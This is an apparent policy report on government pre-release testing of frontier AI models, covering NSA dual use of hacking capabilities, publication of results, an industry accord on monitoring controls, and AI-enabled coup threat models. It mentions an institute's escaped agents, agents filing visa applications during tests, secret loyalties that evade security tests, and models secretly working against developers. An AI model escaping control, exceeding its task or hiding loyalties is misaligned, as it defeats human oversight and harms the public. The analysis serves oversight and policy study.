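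Its leadership has been unstable too. The White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and Commerce gave no reason. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that Arvind Raman, a Commerce official who oversees the center from outside it, became acting director while the administration looked for a permanent one. The administration had not found one by November.

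Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics worry that the White House will politicize the center's judgments and that its findings might be softened to please the technology industry. Others expect that being closer to the president would give the center more prominence, and perhaps more money.

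The center's tests had little influence on the Fable 5 decision in June, so a direct line to the White House could let officials hear from people who have tested a model. But the White House had already removed a director, deleted an announcement and halted publication without such a line. More contact might make the center more useful to the president without giving anyone else more information.

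Britain's example suggests that a testing body with close ties to government can still publish its findings. UK AISI is part of the government, its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, according to Transformer. Yet it published Mythos Preview's hacking scores within a week of the model's announcement and, in 2026, an embarrassing account of its own escaped agents. It does withhold some findings, such as its 2024 biology results.

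On November 19 the White House named Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, to replace Cairncross, according to Boston 25 News' *The Latest*. She could keep or lift the publication halt. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes an October interview in which Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's new Super Intelligence Force, explained that the force is considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims itself. CAISSI already does some of that work. If the force recommends more testing but no publication, the public would have to trust the government's word instead of the companies'.

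### Would publication help attackers?

Officials have a serious argument for keeping some of this secret. Attackers could follow a report that explains how to get past a model's filters. Developers could game a published threshold. If Larkspur's maker knew that a model became "covered" once it broke into 25 of 50 test programs, it could tune Larkspur to stop at 24. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to find out which electricity company has a copy of an unusually good hacking tool.

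The argument can also be taken too far. In August the Pentagon office that tests new weapons removed all its public reports from its website, including some that had been there for years. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that an official feared foreign adversaries would use AI to combine the reports into a profile of American weaknesses. That is possible, but an adversary that planned ahead would already have downloaded the old reports. The office is legally required to publish its annual reports, so a similar requirement for CAISI would not guarantee publication either, though it would let Congress cite a violation of the law if CAISI withheld its reports.

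Publishing overall scores is much less risky than publishing methods. A criminal could learn from UK AISI's score for Mythos Preview on the 32-step attack that the model is good at hacking, which Anthropic had already announced, but not how to make it attack a hospital. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars and publish the results. A hacking score on its own is almost as hard to misuse as a crash rating. The case for secrecy is stronger for biological and nuclear weapons.

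Much of what outsiders want to know about the framework does not concern methods, such as how long officials have to answer a developer, whether a developer can appeal, and what kinds of organization can become partners. Publishing these details seems unlikely to help an attacker. Officials could redact the threshold and the security arrangements and release the rest, which is in effect what the senators requested when they asked for a classified annex. They could also publish the number of trusted partners from each industry without naming them.

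Delaying a report would avoid most of the danger of revealing flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The two institutes' 2024 reports each came out within a month of the model's release. Security researchers who find a flaw commonly give the supplier about 90 days to fix it before they publish. If the government applied that period to Larkspur, released on July 14, its report would come out on October 12. By then the company may have updated the model, which would limit the report's use to customers, but Congress could still use it to judge whether officials had been right to hold the model back. Setting a deadline in advance matters more than its exact length, since CAISI's pause in June had no end date.

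Even where the results must stay secret, the government could publish a short summary for each model that includes the dates of access, the subjects tested, whether testers recommended a change and whether the developer made it. The agency that writes the summary can leave out its own mistakes, so someone with a clearance, such as an inspector general, a congressional committee staffer or a judge, would need to compare it with the full record.

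Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the American center after it published test results on their models in 2024, and OpenAI has since lobbied for the center to have more money and responsibility. The evidence so far therefore doesn't support the fear that developers will share less if they expect publication. But a company whose model did badly might react differently, and under a voluntary arrangement it could stop cooperating.

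## Does early access draw models into military and intelligence use?

Government testers who measure how well a model can hack end up with most of what an intelligence agency would need to hack with it. They have a version that doesn't refuse, because refusals would have hidden what the model can do, and they have the software and prompts they wrote to get the best out of it. Larkspur, the imaginary model from earlier sections, broke into 18 test programs at first and 31 once testers gave it better tools and more attempts. The extra 13 came from the testers' work, which an attacker could reuse against real targets.

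On Larkspur's timetable, government testers get the model 65 days before the public and 30 days before the trusted partners. An agency could spend those 30 days searching a foreign ministry's software for flaws before the ministry or the software's developer could use Larkspur to find and fix them.

### One agency with both jobs

The director of the NSA is responsible for both attack and defense. In addition to leading the agency, which spies on foreign communications, the director commands US Cyber Command, which carries out military hacking operations, and is the national manager for the security of the government's most sensitive networks. Joshua Rudd, then the nominee for the post, discussed these roles in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026). Since June 2026 the director has also been responsible for designating covered models.

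Testing and deployment also share staff. The NSA announced its AI Security Center in September 2023 as part of the office that helps defense companies protect their networks, according to AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). The 2024 memorandum assigned the classified hacking tests to the center. After Anthropic announced Mythos, Rudd set up a task force to work out how to run models from OpenAI, Google and others safely on top-secret networks. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and the AI Security Center supplies most of its technical expertise, according to a Politico report summarized in The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

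Staff who tested models now advise the command that would use the models' hacking skills. It makes sense to consult them because they know how models fail, but they also learned how to bring out those skills.

### What happens to a flaw found during a test

Most hacking tests use flaws that somebody planted or has already fixed. But if testers try Larkspur on real software, it may find a flaw that nobody knew about. Suppose it finds one in a control program that power companies use in both America and Iran. The NSA could tell the supplier, which would protect both countries' power companies, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on Iran's.

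The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or restrict it. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017 and does not appear to have replaced it. An agency that finds a new, publicly unknown flaw reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing or restricting it. Other agencies with a stake have five business days to respond. If the agencies can't resolve a disagreement, the matter goes to a board of agencies chaired by a White House official. The government aims to tell the supplier within seven business days of a decision to disclose, and the agencies reconsider restricted flaws every year.

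The board weighs how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is for intelligence, and how likely it is that someone else will find it. AI changes the last of these most. In a 2017 study of more than 200 secret flaws, RAND researchers estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a typical stockpile in a year. At that rate, the chance of anyone else finding this flaw in the 65 days before Larkspur's release is about 1%. After release, someone who got past the filters and pointed Larkspur at the same program might find it in an afternoon. The flaw is therefore of little use as a long-term secret, which is a reason to tell the supplier, but also a reason for an agency that expects to lose it in July to use it in June.

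The NSA has kept some software flaws secret and reported others. It kept a serious Windows flaw secret for years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting it and published the tool in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the tool to lock computers around the world, including in British hospitals. In January 2020, the agency reported another serious Windows flaw to Microsoft. According to the first public count, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of which it had considered in earlier years, but officials did not say how many they were still keeping secret.

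The charter accepts that agreements with private companies may limit what the government can disclose. If a testing agreement makes everything found during the test confidential, it could prevent agencies from reporting a flaw to the software's supplier, even when they all want to. Outsiders can't check whether the agreements do this because nobody has published them in full. An added clause could remove the doubt by requiring testers to report new flaws to the supplier unless the board decides otherwise. The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws could pass the reports on.

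### The cryptography warning of December 2026

The choice is harder when the weakness is in the mathematics of encryption, because no single supplier can fix it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on two *post-quantum* encryption standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. According to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026), independent reviewers found that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic reportedly showed its results to the US government before publishing them.

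Two days later the NSA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect encryption already in use. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that these were different from the discovery Anthropic had published (the Journal's story appears in Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). The NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms.

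The NSA wrote of a "significant threat". On the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's national cyber director wrote in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argues in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the joint statement was about attacks today, while the NSA's own warning was about adversaries who record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later.

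Both can be right under a rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca. If a message must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and someone will be able to break it in z years, then some messages will be exposed too soon when x + y is greater than z. If z is 15 and y is 5, a bank password that changes every year is safe because 1 + 5 is less than 15, but a spy's name that must stay secret for 20 years is not, because 20 + 5 is more than 15.

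The NSA has an interest in both strong and weak encryption, because it protects American communications and collects other countries' encrypted messages. Its history gives reason for both trust and suspicion. In the 1970s it helped IBM strengthen the DES cipher against a kind of attack that academic researchers would not publish until about 1990, but it also persuaded the company to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden pointed to an NSA back door in a standard random-number generator, and NIST withdrew the standard the next year. Under the 2017 charter, an agency that finds a weakness in NSA-approved encryption must report it to the NSA, which then enters it into the disclosure process.

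In December the protective side seems to have prevailed, at least in part. The NSA told operators of military and intelligence networks to move quickly to remove many encryption methods, including some that websites widely use, according to Sen's *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*. It would hardly have told them to hurry if it wanted to keep a weakness entirely for its own use. But the guidance doesn't mention that anyone has broken or weakened those methods, so a hospital or a foreign bank can't tell which of its systems are at risk. Leaving this out protects users who haven't upgraded yet, though it would equally protect the NSA's ability to read the messages of those who never do.

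The government's options are limited here because the developers made the discoveries themselves and could publish them, as Anthropic did with its separate finding. If NSA staff had found the weakness while testing Larkspur on a classified network, Larkspur's developer might never have learned of it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises another risk, that thieves might steal the method from a developer that keeps such a discovery to itself for long.

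### Buying a model without testing it

The Pentagon did not need testing access to use frontier models. In June and July 2025, it gave four developers contracts worth up to $200 million each to build AI tools for national security. Two of the developers had no agreement with the US testing center at the time.

| Developer | Agreement with the US testing center | Pentagon contract |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024 | July 2025 |
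| OpenAI | August 2024 | June 2025 |
| Google | May 2026 | July 2025 |
| xAI | May 2026 | July 2025 |

If testing access had been the way into military work, Google and xAI should have started later or received less. Four companies are too few to rule out a smaller effect, and testing may have helped Anthropic and OpenAI make useful contacts in government. In 2025, OpenAI also installed a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that moved to a classified network that year. This model, too, was installed for the laboratory's own research, not to check whether it was safe to release.

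The NSA's use of Mythos is harder to classify. According to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the agency was using the model by April 19, 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic announced it. A Bloomberg report from April 30, summarized by Claw Times, described officials comparing it with the agency's own tools for finding software flaws. The Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* adds that it is unclear whether those engineers are involved in active operations.

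In August, current and former officials gave the New York Times a milder account, which Defense One repeats. They described experimental use, in which the NSA tested the defenses of US military networks and evaluated how well Mythos could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Evaluating Mythos on foreign networks is both a test and a use, because it also gives the NSA a list of weaknesses in those networks.

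The NSA probably got the model as a customer or partner rather than as a tester. While the Commerce Department's export controls were in force, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5 in June. This suggests that the NSA was using a service Anthropic could switch off, since an agency with its own copy could presumably have kept it running. The NSA also began using Mythos before the June order gave the agency its part in pre-release testing.

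Britain comes closest to being an example of testing leading to use. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through UK AISI, which received the model for safety testing. It is not publicly known whether the intelligence agencies only help with the tests or also use Mythos to protect British networks or break into foreign ones.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

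When the government buys a model, it and the developer can at least argue about how the model may be used. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to make Claude available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon maintained that the law already governs these uses and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Anthropic replied that the law has not caught up. For example, agencies can buy Americans' location and browsing records without a warrant, and a capable model could combine them into a detailed profile of almost anyone. Anthropic also argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person.

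The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, but the dispute was still open in late August. The NSA, though part of the Pentagon, got exemptions that let it keep using Mythos. Neither of Anthropic's two limits covers hacking foreign networks, so the company could help the NSA against China and Iran without breaking its own rules.

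NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, strengthened the government's position in such arguments. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. According to the law-firm analysis in Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, contracts must also prevent companies from disabling or blocking the use of an AI system the government relies on.

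A testing agreement's limits on use may therefore matter more than before. Suppose Larkspur's maker refuses to sell the model for surveillance of Americans, but gives the NSA a copy of the weights for a hacking test. Unless the agreement forbids other uses, the NSA would then have the capability the company declined to sell. The June order calls for appropriate requirements on use, but the White House has not published the framework that would contain them.

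### What critics want people to notice

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, objects first to the secrecy. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow there, said in an interview excerpted by the institute that if governments used harmful capabilities that companies were building or testing, "we wouldn't know". The evidence from 2026 supports her claim, since nearly everything outsiders know about the NSA and Mythos comes from unnamed sources.

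Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argues more broadly in *Mind the Gap*, a 2024 paper with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, that officials have focused on whether models might help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and have neglected existing military uses, such as intelligence gathering, surveillance and target selection. Mistakes in these uses can kill civilians. The paper adds that developers can't reliably keep personal information out of commercial models, so an adversary could use the same models for its own surveillance, and that building such models into military systems gives attackers new ways to compromise those systems. It concludes that it may be necessary to keep military AI and personal data separate from commercial models.

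Pre-release testing mostly fits this description, since the 2024 memorandum left each agency to judge the models it wanted to use. Larkspur could pass every test in May without anyone outside the armed forces asking how often it mistakes a civilian truck for a missile launcher. But the argument is more about what officials buy and choose to test than about early access. The Pentagon bought models from two companies that had no testing agreement, so ending pre-release testing would leave most of what Khlaaf objects to in place.

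Supporters of early access for intelligence agencies reply that defenders need the time. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "insane" for those agencies to lack early access to models that could be used for hacking and cyberdefense, and he also wanted the Commerce Department involved, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). The NSA protects military networks, so a month with Larkspur could let it fix weaknesses before a foreign service with a similar model finds them. This is a good reason to give the model to the NSA's defenders, but it isn't a reason to give it to the agency's hackers too.

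Some also argue that states will get the models anyway. The United States can clearly buy any model on sale, and Anthropic estimated in 2026 that tools comparable to Mythos could be widely available within six to 24 months. Refusing early access would not keep hacking models from intelligence agencies for long, but it would keep them from having a version without safeguards before the companies whose software they might attack can use the model for defense.

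### The framework that used to limit use

In October 2024, a supporter of early access could also have pointed to the written limits in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which the Biden administration issued as a companion to its memorandum. The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. It also required agencies to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

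These bans would have done little to limit hacking. The framework treated some of the most dangerous malware, such as code that an AI rewrites without human oversight in ways that risk unintended effects, as a "high-impact" use. Agencies could proceed with such uses if they took extra precautions. An NSA analyst who used an early copy of Larkspur to hack a foreign ministry would not have broken any of the bans.

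The framework is probably no longer in force, because it took its authority from section 4.2 of the 2024 memorandum, which NSPM-11 rescinded. Some agencies may have kept parts of it in their own rules. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". NSPM-11 itself bans using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. The surveillance ban covers only what was already prohibited, so it does not settle Anthropic's question about bulk purchases of personal data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, criticizes NSPM-11 for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

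NSPM-11 also orders the Pentagon to update its main directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, which put the deadline at September 3.

### Would separating testers from users work?

The idea of separating the NSA's protective work from its spying predates frontier AI. In December 2013, a panel President Obama appointed after the Snowden leaks recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency and giving Cyber Command its own leader. Obama did neither, and in 2016 the NSA merged its defensive and spying branches. The NSA set up a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019 but kept it inside the agency.

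The strictest separation of testing from use would keep unreleased models away from intelligence agencies altogether and have a civilian body, such as the Commerce Department's testing center, run the tests. The 2024 memorandum went part of the way by preventing the civilian institute's testers from becoming users, but it still allowed agencies that were likely to use the models to test them.

Keeping the NSA out completely would be risky, because a civilian tester without its knowledge of real attacks might approve a model that an experienced attacker could do a great deal with. The NSA could also buy Larkspur on the day of its release, so even a perfect separation would delay the agency's use of it by only 65 days in this example.

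A narrower separation would keep most of the expertise. NSA specialists could write tests and help score them, while a civilian body or a federally funded laboratory held and ran the model. Staff who saw the results would not move to operations for a set period, and the prompts and software built for the test would stay with the tester. Newly found flaws would be reported to suppliers by default. If Larkspur stayed on its developer's servers for the unclassified tests, the developer could check its logs to see whether anyone had directed the model at a real network. For the classified tests, someone outside the NSA, such as an inspector general, would have to read the logs.

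Under these rules, the NSA's network defenders could not use a prompt that had worked in the test on a military network the next morning, unless the rules made an exception for defensive work. Such an exception seems reasonable, but it would need careful limits, because a prompt that finds a flaw in an American system will usually find the same flaw in a foreign system running the same software.

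## Does early access make AI companies and the state too dependent on each other?

A government that wants to test each new version of Larkspur needs the goodwill of the company that makes it, because a company in a voluntary program can stop sending models. The company also needs the government's goodwill, because officials can delay a release. Mutual dependence becomes *entanglement* when it weakens either side's independence. A testing agency might soften a bad result to keep its access, and a company might keep quiet about a bad policy to protect its launch date.

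Contact between AI companies and the government is weak evidence that they are too dependent on each other, since nobody can test a model without dealing with the people who built it. The best evidence would be a decision that would have been different without the relationship. The public record for 2026 contains many arrangements that could lead to such decisions, but hardly any proven cases.

### Companies that help write the rules

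Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft of the June order's framework, according to Axios. Regulated companies often comment on draft rules, but in ordinary federal rulemaking those comments usually go on a public record, so small rivals can see what large companies asked for. In this case, outsiders don't know what the three companies requested or whether officials changed anything. An official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies, but Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objects that the public can't see who is helping to shape the framework.

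The companies have a more visible role in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

1. technical controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking into systems unintentionally
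2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", and its terms set no penalty for companies that ignore it. It names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation.

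The accord's most lasting effect may come from its provision for regular meetings. The signatories agreed to use them to develop standards, which could later become laws or regulations, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Six companies may therefore write the first draft of rules that bind all their competitors. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct even for companies that stayed out. If Larkspur's maker had not signed and one of its agents damaged a bank's systems, the bank's lawyers could still ask in court why the company had no outside auditor.

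According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Scott Kupor, who helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, and other officials believe that audits and reports to boards have consequences under securities law that rival ordinary government oversight. Directors could be sued for fraud if they receive an alarming audit and still let the company reassure investors. But the threat is weaker for private companies, which have to disclose far less. At the time of the signing, Anthropic was still preparing its stock-market listing and OpenAI had postponed its own. Securities suits also compensate investors, so they would not help a hospital whose records an AI agent had destroyed.

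### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

Trump announced the force five days after the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Kupor, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael of the Defense Department. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the force held its first official meeting on October 15, where it adopted a charter and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The force's 120-day deadline is about February 12, 2027, if counted from that meeting, or February 1 if counted from Trump's announcement.

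According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the task force also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and a working group to put the accord into practice. The task force discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

The Super Intelligence Force's first case involved Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders warned AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Clayton cited the incident as a reason to consider making reports mandatory. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*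 quotes him as saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible." This is some evidence against excessive dependence, because the officials publicly criticized a company that had signed their accord less than three weeks earlier. A binding reporting rule would be stronger evidence of their independence.

### The advantage of being in the room

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies attended the August briefing on the framework. Those companies could learn what officials expect and plan their releases accordingly, while competitors who weren't there would have to guess.

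Even a process with published rules would favor large companies, because much of its cost is the same whatever a company's size. Suppose taking part requires staff with security clearances, lawyers and a secure facility, which together cost $5 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.025% of it on the process, while one with $50 million would spend 10%.

The framework reportedly covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities, so most small companies would avoid these costs. Nolan reports that some people see this as an advantage for companies trying to catch up. Developers of open-weight models, however, worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. A hospital's lawyers, for example, would probably recommend Larkspur, which the government had tested, over an open model that the process didn't cover.

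The feared effect on the market has not yet been measured. The known delays in 2026 affected two of the largest developers. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 13 days to release GPT-5.6.

### A release date as a reward

An official could favor a company by taking longer to clear its rivals' models. Suppose two companies submit similar models on the same day, and the government clears one company's model in four days and the other's in 28. The first company would have more than three weeks to sign up customers before its rival could launch. With no deadline for decisions and no public rules, the second company would struggle to show that the difference was unjustified.

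In one hypothetical from the Center for American Progress, the administration secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. In another, a president holds back one company's model but clears one from a company his family has invested in. The Center adds that officials could demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release.

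No public evidence shows that any of this has happened. Anthropic's treatment in 2026 is the most suspicious case, because the Commerce Department restricted its models while the company was fighting the Pentagon over military contracts. But the Center concedes that another administration might also have restricted a model so capable of hacking. Companies also still criticize the government. OpenAI objected to the release process while waiting for clearance, and Anthropic sued the Pentagon.

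The Justice Department has since gained another way to coordinate how the government treats AI companies. An October 13 memorandum set up a task force that can ask prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Such notice could prevent two offices from pursuing the same company in conflicting ways. It could also give senior officials a chance to protect a company they like, although the memorandum doesn't require prosecutors to get the task force's approval.

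### Shared staff and shared secrets

Several people have worked in both government and the AI industry. Paul Nakasone, who directed the NSA until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June, two years before the June 2026 order gave the NSA director the power to label models. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic. Kupor spent years at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in AI developers. The investor David Sacks will lead the science advisers' study for the Super Intelligence Force, according to CNA. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia signed the accord and sells chips to the other signatories, still advises the president on AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

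These moves do not prove that anyone's decisions were biased. Sacks, for instance, told AI leaders who wanted to slow down to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). But incentives matter even when nobody is corrupt. A government tester who could double her salary by moving to Larkspur's maker has a reason to stay on friendly terms with it. Keeping industry people out would also cause problems, because Clayton has no background in technology and has to rely on people who do, many of whom come from the companies.

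Secrecy makes all this harder to check, and the government and the companies can share an interest in hiding the same mistake. Suppose testers find that an AI model can break into hospital systems, officials clear it anyway, and criminals later use it to shut down a hospital. Before the release, the company and the officials might have exposed each other's errors, but now the test report would embarrass them both.

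### The fear of concentrated power

The most serious version of the worry concerns AI much more capable than today's. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They start from the premise that people who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders. In August 1991, an attempted coup against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

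The three authors argue that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to them personally. The head of an AI project could build a system with a secret loyalty that security tests don't detect and that takes effect after the armed forces have adopted the system. Or a few people in a company or government could have exclusive access to systems that outperform everyone else at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, and use that advantage to take over.

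Early access most directly raises the problem of exclusive access. Under Larkspur's timetable, only the government and the company have the model for 30 days. With a model like those of 2026, this would mainly give them a head start in hacking. If a model could also plan a campaign better than any human strategist, a month of exclusive access would be far more dangerous.

The same authors want governments to oversee frontier AI projects more closely, which officials can't do without some access. If officials never saw Larkspur, its maker's executives would have it to themselves for longer, and the authors fear company leaders as well as politicians. They recommend that AI projects share their systems with several parties, check them for secret loyalties and enforce rules against misuse, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. On this view, the danger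 depends on how many independent bodies have a model at the same time and whether they can watch one another. Giving Larkspur to the NSA alone would increase the danger, while giving it on the same day to the NSA, a civilian testing body and specialists working for both parties in Congress would reduce it.

Wider sharing makes theft more likely. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of letting the model leak, sharing it with five would carry about a 10% risk (1 − 0.98^5). Supervised access on the developer's own servers would lower that risk.

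The coup argument depends on AI advancing far beyond its present level and on one project staying well ahead. If rivals catch up within weeks, the advantage of exclusive access disappears before anyone can do much with it. But the argument doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions today, because institutions tend to keep powers they acquired for good reasons.

Some writers expect the state to take control of AI companies gradually. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would eventually run the development of superintelligence, perhaps through a joint venture with the companies. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis expected the government to gain control mainly through regulation, contracts and similar means, without taking over the companies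 outright. Some events of 2026 fit their forecast. In 2024 officials had asked only to test models, but by the summer of 2026 they were choosing some of the models' first customers. The September accord is evidence against the forecast, since it leaves the companies to arrange their own checks.

Public money would make AI companies and the state more dependent on each other than testing does. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government "backstop" for loans for the company's infrastructure. She withdrew the idea after a backlash, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI didn't want such guarantees. Transformer's *A federal AI backstop is not as insane as it sounds* argues that public financing could make sense if AI is vital to national security and private investors can't pay for it, and that the government should perhaps get shares in return. The government took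 a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. A government that owned part of Larkspur's maker might watch it more closely, but it would also lose money whenever its testers delayed a release.

### The risk of a state that knows too little

Supporters of early access can reply that denying it would make the government more dependent on the companies. Officials who can't examine Larkspur themselves have to accept its maker's account of what it can do, and the company alone decides whether it is safe enough to sell. Clayton makes a similar case for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between government and industry.

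A testing body with a $10 million budget that accepts staff and computing power from Anthropic, as the company offered in June 2026, could come to depend on the company much as the Federal Aviation Administration depended on Boeing. The agency was in close contact with Boeing but lacked enough specialists of its own, which is part of why it let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators criticized the arrangement for its conflicts of interest.

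The reply makes a convincing case for access, but it doesn't justify secret rules or open-ended power over releases. Under a published procedure with fixed deadlines, officials could still learn everything they now learn about Larkspur.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies could also let outside evaluators work inside them, which would give the public a source of information besides the company and the state. Amodei proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

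OpenAI has the better-documented plan of the two companies. In November it announced agreements with four organizations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, evaluators can talk to the engineers and see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
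| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment |
| Goodfire | Analyze models during training to help debug them |

*Alignment* here means whether a model does what it should. Embedded outside evaluators get earlier and deeper access than most government testers. An evaluator embedded at Larkspur's maker could study the model in February, two months before engineers started using it, whereas government testers arrive in May. Unlike governments, outside evaluators also have no intelligence officers who might want to use the model. They can't replace government testers entirely, because judging whether Larkspur's answers would help build a nuclear weapon requires classified information they don't have.

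The evaluators may come to depend on the companies instead. OpenAI chose its four evaluators and described its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them (quoted in Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Even an evaluator that charged nothing would feel that pressure, because it needs access to do its work.

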